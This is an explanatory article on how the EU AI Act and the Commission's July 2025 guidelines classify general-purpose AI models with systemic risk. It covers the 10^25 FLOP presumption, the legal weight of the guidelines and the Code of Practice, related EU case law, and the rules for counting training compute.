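# How the EU AI Office interprets "high-impact capabilities" and the 10^25 FLOP presumption

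## The legal test and the compute presumption in the AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last in August 2028. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks on which companies build many of those products. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, and providers of the most capable models have additional duties.

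A model's place in that upper group depends on the phrase "high-impact capabilities" and on a figure of 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises model providers through its AI Office. In July 2025 the Commission published its interpretation of both in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

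### The definitions

Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition applies whether the provider sells access to the model or offers it as a free download. Models still in research, development or prototyping are excluded until they reach the market.

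Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only as those that equal or surpass the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

Article 3(65) builds on that definition to define systemic risk. It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on a model. Read literally, the word "specific" excludes a harm that any small model could cause equally well, however common that harm is. In answers published in early 2025, the European Commission cited a lower barrier to developing chemical or biological weapons and a loss of control over autonomous models as examples of systemic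 risk.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. In the Act, FLOP measures the total amount of work, while chip makers use a similar abbreviation for speed, the number of operations per second. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes a language model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100 graphics chips. At half the chips' peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on ten thousand H100s. In its early 2025 answers, the Commission put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions of euros.

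### Article 51

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that has high-impact capabilities, as judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Article 51(1)(b) covers a model that the Commission decides has capabilities or impact equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must weigh criteria in Annex XIII, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and the tools the model can operate.

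Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities within the meaning of Article 51(1)(a) if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider that disagrees has to produce the evidence, and the Commission does not have to test the model to show that it is among the best. Article 51 contains no presumption that a model trained with less computation lacks high-impact capabilities, and such a model can still qualify on its measured abilities or by designation.

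Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, including the 10^25 FLOP figure, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. A delegated act changes details of an EU law under a power that the law itself gives the Commission, so a new threshold does not need a new round of legislation. Oddly, the provision refers to thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 contains no threshold in the ordinary sense, only the reference to tools and benchmarks. In the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, the figure is still 10^25.

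The Act's preamble gives the legislature's reasons for using training computation in numbered recitals. Recital 111 describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and the 10^25 figure as an "initial threshold". It also says that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once the model is on the market, which is late for a regime meant to have safeguards in place before release. A practical advantage of computation is that developers know it early. Recital 112, which the Commission's guidelines quote, says that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate the computing resources up front, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

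Training compute is a convenient but imperfect proxy for capability. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ considerably in ability, and better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation. Article 51(3) names algorithmic improvements as a ground for changing the threshold, so the drafters clearly expected the proxy to become less accurate over time.

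### What classification sets in motion

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, a provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack and theft. These duties are in addition to those of all providers of general-purpose models, which must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.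 Open-source providers are exempt from some of these basic duties, but lose the exemptions if their model is classified as having systemic risk. A provider can show that it meets its duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 or by other adequate means.

Article 52 sets out the procedure, again in the European Commission's text. A provider whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting it or the provider learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds those arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands. If the Commission learns of a model whose provider failed to notify it, it may designate the model as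 one with systemic risk. A provider whose model was designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### A definition without a yardstick

Every step of this procedure except counting operations depends on Article 3(64), which provides very little guidance. It specifies no models, benchmarks or scores. "The most advanced" models could be the leading two or three or the leading twenty. "Recorded" could mean recorded by a developer in its own release notes, by an academic leaderboard, or by the AI Office. The article also does not specify how to treat a model that matches the leaders at programming but trails them at everything else.

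The definition is also relative, so its content changes whenever a stronger model appears. The European Commission accepted this in its early 2025 answers, which tied systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The 10^25 figure changes only if the Commission adopts a delegated act. Unless it is adjusted, growing training runs will likely put more and more models above 10^25 that are not close to the most advanced. Article 51(1)(a) refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for judging capability directly, but the Commission's guidelines leave it to future delegated acts to specify them.

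In practice, classification has therefore depended mostly on the compute figure. The European Commission's published answers call the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition". That label describes Article 51(1)(a) loosely, because the legal condition is capability and the threshold only supports a presumption about it, but it is close to accurate about how a provider finds out that it has to notify. The difference matters once a provider contests the presumption or the Commission wants to cover a model below the threshold, because someone then has to decide what the most advanced models can do and whether the model in question matches them.

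### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

The Commission's guidelines also use a lower compute figure to help determine whether a model is general-purpose, and so whether Chapter V applies to it. The indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. A model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP would therefore normally be a general-purpose model, subject to the basic duties, but the law would not presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

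The figure is based on recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as sufficiently general. The recital does not specify how much data is large. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single figure can cover both. To choose that figure, the Commission looked at eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

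The criterion is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the criterion because of the type of output it produces. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if it can competently handle a wide range of tasks.

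In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images, framed as a rebuttable presumption. The AI Office called training compute an "imperfect proxy" even then, but considered benchmarks "still too immature" for reliable classification and wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily. The Commission later raised the threshold tenfold because it changed the reference models. A footnote in the final guidelines explains that several of the models behind the draft figure were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which the Commission decided were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group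 that tracks AI development, had identified at least 201 models trained with enough compute to meet the higher threshold and another 126 that might have been.

The 10^25 presumption is part of the Act, so changing it takes a delegated act or an amendment by the legislature. But the 10^23 criterion exists only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise or withdraw on its own.

### The AI Office and the timetable

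National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers. Its AI Office, which it set up within its own administration in 2024, receives notifications from providers, talks to them and monitors their compliance. The office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to a reply from Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, expanded the office's remit by giving it exclusive supervision of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes.

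The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers then had to notify the Commission, which could accept or reject their arguments and designate models, but could not penalise anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. The Commission can now demand information and access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is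 not enough.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines extend this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle, which includes the provider's later development of it. On that reading, an update in 2026 to a model from early 2025 does not bring the deadline forward. A new large pre-training run (the long first phase of training that gives a model its general abilities) starts a new model, whose provider must comply from the day of release.

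## What legal weight the guidelines and the Code carry

The Act defines high-impact capabilities and sets the 10^25 figure, but most of the detail a provider needs is in texts of lower legal rank. The following table lists them in order of legal force.

| Text | Who produces it | Legal effect | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Parliament and Council | Binding | New legislation, or a delegated act where the Act allows one |
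| Delegated acts, e.g. under Article 51(3) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding | Another delegated act |
| Implementing acts | Commission, with a committee of national representatives | Binding | Another implementing act |
| Guidelines (Article 96) | Commission | Do not bind providers, but limit the Commission's own discretion | Commission decision |
| Code of Practice (Article 56) | Independent experts; the Commission assesses it | Voluntary way to show compliance | Review with the AI Office's help |
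| Published answers | AI Office | Explanation only | An edit to a web page |
| JRC studies | Outside experts | None | New studies |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the law firm COBALT lists as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, restated Article 97's conditions for delegated acts, which would apply to any change in the 10^25 figure. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews every five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. A delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. A new threshold therefore needs no vote in its favour, but either the Parliament or the Council can block it, whereas neither can veto guidelines.

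Implementing acts in this area mostly concern procedure. In its guidelines, the European Commission announced further implementing acts under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) on how it will evaluate models and set fines.

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the practical implementation of the Act. The subjects it lists, such as prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, do not include general-purpose models. The July 2025 guidelines therefore rest on the article's opening words, which are broad enough to cover these models. After a public consultation in April and May 2025, the Commission presented an earlier version of the guidelines to the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, on 30 June. It also took advice from a pool of experts that its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had set up to help classify models.

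The AI Office's published answers mostly restate the guidelines in simpler language. If the two conflict, a provider should follow the guidelines, since those are the basis for enforcement. The six JRC studies, written by outside experts and published in October 2025, do not state the Commission's position. Providers and the Commission can both cite them as expert opinion, but neither has to accept them.

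Texts with this lowest level of legal weight keep appearing, and one now interprets the Code, which is itself guidance on how to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report that its digital department published in October, covers the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose as a lawyer would analyse a statute, and adds a detailed checklist.

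### Paragraph 9 and the Court's case law

Paragraph 9 of the European Commission's guidelines states that they do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act with authority. It also states that they set out the interpretation on which the Commission "will base its enforcement action". The Commission can penalise a provider only for breaching the Act, not for ignoring the guidelines. But disagreeing with the Commission's reading is risky, because the Commission decides whom to investigate and fine.

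Most EU court rulings on whether the Commission may depart from its own guidelines come from competition law. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). The Commission had fined makers of insulated district heating pipes for running a cartel. It calculated the fines using guidelines it had adopted after the infringements and even after the hearings. Several companies argued that they had been entitled to expect the older method, which they said started from a company's turnover in the relevant product.

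The Court ruled against the companies, holding that traders cannot expect an existing situation to last if the Commission has discretion to change it. This applied both to the level of past fines and to the method used to calculate them. Two companies had also relied on a draft of the Commission's Leniency Notice, which offered lower fines to cartel members that cooperated. The Court held that they could not rely on it because the text was plainly a draft. The published notice did create an expectation, but only that the Commission would reduce a fine by a certain percentage, with no assurance about how it would calculate the fine before the reduction.

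In the same judgment, the Court said more generally that an institution that publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it then departs from them, a court may find that it breached general principles of law. One of these is equal treatment, which requires an authority to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to. Another is the protection of legitimate expectations, which covers people who relied on a clear assurance from the authority. An institution can still depart from its own rules in an individual case if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

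The limit applies only to the institution that published the rules, as the Court's judgment of 13 December 2012 shows, in a case that a law journal reported as *Expedia* (2013). According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the French competition authority had imposed a €5 million fine over an online travel agency that Expedia and the French railway company SNCF had created. Expedia pointed to a Commission notice that treated agreements between companies with small market shares as too minor to matter. The market-share thresholds were 10% for agreements between competitors and 15% for agreements between companies at different levels of a supply chain, according to the law firm MLGTS. The Court held that the notice bound only the Commission, so a national authority could act against an agreement below those thresholds.

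The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) called that part of the ruling "neither surprising nor controversial". It objected that the Court, having already answered the French court's question, went on to give its own view of when a restriction of competition is significant. This is a warning for AI providers, because once a case reaches the Court, the judges interpret the law themselves and may read it more strictly or more loosely than the Commission does.

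Both cases are about competition law, so applying them to the AI Act is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the Court stated the rule for institutions in general. I would not treat the two sets of guidelines as equivalent, though. The fining guidelines in *Dansk Rørindustri* governed how the Commission used its discretion to set fines within a legal maximum. Much of the AI guidelines interprets legal terms, such as what "cumulative" training computation includes, and the Commission does not have the final say on what those terms mean. Publishing its interpretation limits how it can treat providers but does not make that interpretation legally correct.

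### Relying on the guidelines and contesting them

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including 10^24 for safety testing that did not improve the model. The European Commission's guidelines allow the company to exclude such purely diagnostic computation, which brings the total down to 9.5 × 10^24, so the presumption does not apply. If the company relied on the guidelines and did not notify the Commission, *Dansk Rørindustri* would give it a strong defence against a fine, even if the Commission later decided that the exclusion was a mistake.

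The defence has limits, some of which the Commission wrote into the text. Paragraph 9 reserves a case-by-case assessment. The list of computation that need not count "may change as technology evolves", and paragraph 116 allows the Commission to amend or withdraw the guidelines. A provider can therefore rely on the current wording, but not on its remaining in force. The July 2025 document is also, according to its title page, an approval of the content of a *draft* communication. The Commission could cite the Court's remarks about drafts against a provider, but that argument looks weak because the Commission expressly stated, when it published the text, that enforcement would follow it.

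A stricter revision could raise the question of whether the Commission may apply it to earlier conduct. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the European Court of Justice accepted that fining guidelines can count as "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on retroactive punishment. The test is whether the change was reasonably foreseeable, and the Court expects professionals to take legal advice on such risks. The pipe makers in that case, who had been fined for running a cartel, lost because the Court found they should have foreseen the change. An AI provider would probably have a stronger case because it would be disputing whether it had done anything wrong, while the pipe makers were disputing only the size of their fines.

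Relying on the guidelines gives less protection outside the Commission's proceedings. National authorities do not enforce model providers' duties, so the exact situation in *Expedia* is unlikely to recur. A national court could still have to interpret the Act, for instance in a contract dispute between a model provider and a company whose product uses the model. The guidelines would not bind that court, which could ask the Court of Justice for a ruling.

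A provider that finds the guidelines too strict would normally have to wait for a decision addressed to it, such as a rejected rebuttal, a designation or a fine, because EU courts generally do not hear direct challenges to texts without binding effect. It could then argue that the guidelines misread the Act. The Commission would have to justify its decision under the Act itself and could not rely on the guidelines alone. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, likewise, the legal basis for the fines was the underlying regulation, and the guidelines only described the method. But few companies will risk a fine and years of litigation over a disputed method of counting, so in practice the guidelines have more influence on providers than paragraph 9 suggests.

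### What the Code covers and what it leaves to the guidelines

According to paragraph 10 of the European Commission's guidelines, the guidelines address which models the duties cover, who counts as their provider and which exemptions apply, while the Code sets out specific measures that providers may take to meet the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Neither of those provisions concerns classification or notification, so signing the Code does not settle whether a model has high-impact capabilities or replace a notification under Article 52. The Code uses the idea of capability in its own ways, mainly once a provider is already managing systemic risk.

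Providers can sign the Code's safety chapter without admitting that their models have systemic risk. Article 56(7) allows providers of models without systemic risk to sign up to the commitments for models that have it, and the signatories include several companies whose models are far behind the most capable ones.

Independent experts drafted the Code in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for the small number whose models have systemic risk.

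### Adequacy, approval and the missing presumption

The Code gained its legal role only when the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that it was adequate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported the confirmation on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. Under Article 56(6), the Commission and the Board assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Their assessment does not certify that any company follows the code.

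The Omnibus rewrote this paragraph of the Act in July 2026. Under the earlier text, the AI Office assessed codes together with the Board, which is made up of national governments' representatives. Now the Commission assesses them, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and must publish its assessment.

The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so give it "general validity" within the Union. Paragraph 99 of the guidelines still mentions this power. The Act never defined "general validity", but the EU's data protection law uses the phrase for codes of conduct that companies can choose whether to join, so approval would probably not have forced companies such as Meta to follow the Code. It would have given the Code the formal backing of a binding act and made it harder to argue that its measures were inadequate. In a recital to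 the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explained that approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not amend, lets the Commission adopt binding common rules by implementing act if a code is not ready in time or proves inadequate. Unlike the Code, those rules would apply to every provider. The Commission considers the Code adequate, so it has had no reason to use this power for general-purpose models.

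If a provider complied with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request), it would have a presumption of conformity. The Commission would then have to show that the provider had not met the duties the standard covers. The Code carries less legal weight, because a signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still examine whether the signatory's measures satisfy the Act.

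The difference arises because harmonised standards go through a formal request and approval, and their references appear in the EU's Official Journal, while a code needs only a finding of adequacy. In paragraph 100 the European Commission describes a code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are available. That may take a long time, since late standards were one reason the legislature postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. If standards arrive late or are unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications by implementing act under Article 41.

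### What signing changes

The main benefit of signing the Code is narrower supervision. Under paragraph 94, the Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, so the company does not have to justify its whole approach from scratch. The Commission may also count commitments a signatory has carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, although paragraph 96 does not guarantee any particular reduction. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the subjects that chapter covers.

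The European Commission also promised in its published answers that, in the first year, the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not implemented all of them immediately. It would assume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. That assurance ended on 2 August 2026.

Signatories also have some influence over how the Code works in practice. They belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the task force first met at the end of January 2026 and that its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

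A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, but it must report its measures to the AI Office and show why they are adequate. In paragraph 95 of the guidelines, the European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

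The gap analysis gives the Code influence over companies that rejected it, and early enforcement seems to have strengthened that influence. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process first-hand, but from the providers' side. If he describes the office's position accurately, it goes a little further than the Act, which requires providers to meet their legal duties but not to match the Code chapter by chapter.

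Providers that sign the Code can still face questions from the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

### Who has signed

When the Commission published the first list on 1 August 2025, it had 26 companies on it, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's list was down to 21 full signatories:

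- Large American developers and technology companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- Others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It had publicly supported that chapter but criticised other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as overreach.

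Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires. The US government also objected and, Bertuzzi reported, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That complaint is legally wrong, since Meta's refusal was not itself a breach, but the incentives to sign give it some force. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's leading developers, are also absent from the list of signatories.

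Most leading Western developers of frontier models have therefore accepted the safety chapter, whatever they think of the rest. This has limited bearing on classification, because a company can sign the chapter and still argue that a particular model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

### Soft law in place of delegated acts

The guidelines and the Code are what lawyers call soft law, meaning texts that are not binding but shape behaviour. One objection is that the Commission is using soft law to settle questions that Article 51(3) reserved for delegated acts. The guidelines do not change the 10^25 figure, but they determine what counts towards it, which can have the same effect. In the example above, excluding the safety tests took a model from just above the threshold to just below it, and the Parliament and the Council had no opportunity to object.

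Article 53(5) strengthens the objection. It empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate items in a model's technical documentation, including the computation used in training. The annex to the guidelines addresses much of the same subject. The guidelines also contain numbers that are not in the Act, such as the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models and a one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model.

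The Commission has a good reply on the counting rules, because it cannot enforce a compute threshold without deciding what to count. If it had published nothing, it would still have applied some method in private. Publication lets providers plan and, under *Dansk Rørindustri*, limits the Commission's freedom to treat them inconsistently. The Court can still correct a mistaken reading. Article 53(5) gives the Commission a power, not a duty, and concerns documentation rather than classification.

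The legislature's conduct also supports the Commission. A year after the guidelines appeared, the European Parliament and Council amended Articles 56, 96 and 97 and left the arrangement for general-purpose models in place. They even removed some of the Commission's powers to adopt binding implementing acts, on the ground that uniform binding conditions should exist "only where strictly necessary". This makes it unlikely that the legislature felt bypassed, though it does not amount to approval of every paragraph in the guidelines.

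The reply is less convincing for the new numerical thresholds. A court could accept that "large amount of data" needs interpretation and still doubt that interpretation leads to exactly 10^23 or one third. The Commission is protected by the fact that the 10^23 figure is only indicative. The thresholds also mostly spare companies from duties, and a company that benefits from a generous reading has no reason to challenge it. Downstream businesses and civil society groups are more likely to have reason to complain, but they would find it harder to bring a case before the Court. Some of these readings could therefore be applied for years without a judge examining them.

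## How training compute is counted against the 10^25 line

Whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can depend on what its provider counts. Article 51(2) refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Recital 111 adds that this covers activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It lists pre-training, fine-tuning (shorter training that adapts the model) and synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material). The European Commission turned this into counting rules in an annex to its guidelines.

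Under the general rule in paragraph 119, providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what counts and what doesn't instead of a closed list, because training methods change too fast for a list to stay complete. The rule's wording is a little narrower than the recital's. A provider can leave out a failed experiment because it contributes nothing to the model's capabilities, but a literal reading of the recital might include it because engineers ran it in the hope of improving the model.

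Under paragraph 118, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts toward the lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP, so a model's correct total for that criterion can differ from its correct total for the 10^25 threshold.

### What a provider has to count

Parameter updates usually make up most of the total compute. For each update, the training software runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass), calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters. All of this counts, in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to be safer is included because it also changes the parameters.

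If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it should count the forward passes used to generate the data, including those for samples it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and counts all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest. The Commission mentions only forward passes here, so the compute used to train the model that generated the samples apparently does not count.

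A provider counts the compute that produced any existing parameters it uses, whether it averages the parameters of several trained models, which is called merging, or starts a training run from an existing model's parameters instead of random numbers. For example, a company that starts from its own earlier model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it with another 7 × 10^24 FLOP has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

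### What it can leave out

Paragraph 122 of the European Commission's guidelines lists six kinds of compute that need not count:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data.
- Purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing).
- Work that helps only through what people learn from it, such as research that leads to a more efficient training technique, or a failed experiment in synthetic data whose results the provider discards.
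- Training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another.
- Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training, or a value function, which predicts how well an attempt will turn out.
- Recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, which training software can delete to save memory and calculate again when the backward pass needs them.

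Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. If evaluations counted, a provider just below the line would have a reason to test less. Recomputing all activations requires an extra forward pass, which raises the number of operations by about a third without making the model any better.

The rules on synthetic data are harder to apply. Compute used to generate discarded samples counts, but compute used in a failed experiment "whose results are discarded" does not. A provider might generate a large batch, find the quality poor and delete nearly all of it. The annex does not specify how much of a batch the provider must keep for the deletion to count as selection rather than a failed experiment.

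Another odd result is that a provider can lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data. Competitors can then train on the data, but a provider whose model is slightly above the line might accept that to get below it.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, asked the Commission to exclude synthetic data from the count. It argued that providers rarely use all of a generated dataset in the final training mix and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. The rule on discarded samples partly addresses this problem, because a provider that counts everything it generated does not have to trace which samples it used.

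A provider that buys a private dataset may not know the size of the model that generated it or how many samples the seller rejected. The AI Office's draft of April 2025 allowed reasonable estimates if the provider documented its method. The final annex has no such provision, so the provider has to rely on the general error margin. There is also no specific rule for a dataset that a company uses to train three models. Under the general rule, all the compute used to generate the dataset probably counts toward each model's total.

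### Counting from the hardware

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of graphics chips or other hardware units, L is the time they were in use in seconds, H is the peak theoretical performance of each unit in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the units achieved. If a provider mixes chips of different types, H is an average weighted by the number of each. If it adds or removes chips during training, it applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

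Most of the uncertainty is in utilisation (U). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), one of the six JRC studies, puts typical utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. A provider that assumes 50% when it achieved 40% overstates its total compute by a quarter.

H depends on the number format. Halving the precision, for example from 16-bit to 8-bit, roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. All operations count equally whatever their precision, so a provider that trains with 8-bit numbers needs to use the 8-bit peak and a utilisation figure measured against that peak. Erben and colleagues support equal counting, arguing that higher precision improves a model only marginally for the same number of operations.

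The formula works for any training technique, but chip logs also include work that does not count toward the threshold, such as evaluations and failed runs. The provider has to subtract this work or keep it on separate machines.

### Counting from the architecture

The other method starts from the model itself. In general, the compute equals the number of forward passes in training multiplied by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward. For some large, dense language models built on the transformer, the standard design, the European Commission accepts a short approximation:

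C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4. D counts repeated data each time it is used. One of the Commission's unnamed reference models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

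"Dense" means that every parameter is active for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. For such a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any one token, and 20 trillion training tokens, the short formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if P counts all the parameters and 6 × 10^24 if it counts only the active ones. The second figure is much closer to the work the chips actually did, and it falls below the 10^25 line. The AI Office's draft defined P as the active parameters and so covered both designs. The final annex restricts the formula to dense models, so providers of sparse ones must use the general method, although using active parameters in the formula, as Erben and colleagues recommend, gives a similar result.

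The short formula also leaves out the computation used for attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others in the text, which grows with the length of the input. The annex treats this computation as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets that condition, since one twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. The 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the annex cites, uses the width of the network's layers, typically some thousands, instead of the number of parameters, so the annex probably contains an error.

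For ordinary training, the short formula gives a result close to that of a detailed calculation. Erben and colleagues compared the two on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which very long texts made up only about 5% of training. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. A provider that trains mainly on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

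### A model close to the line

Suppose that a company trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware formula gives nearly the same figure if the company used 10,000 H100 chips for about 20 days at half their peak speed.

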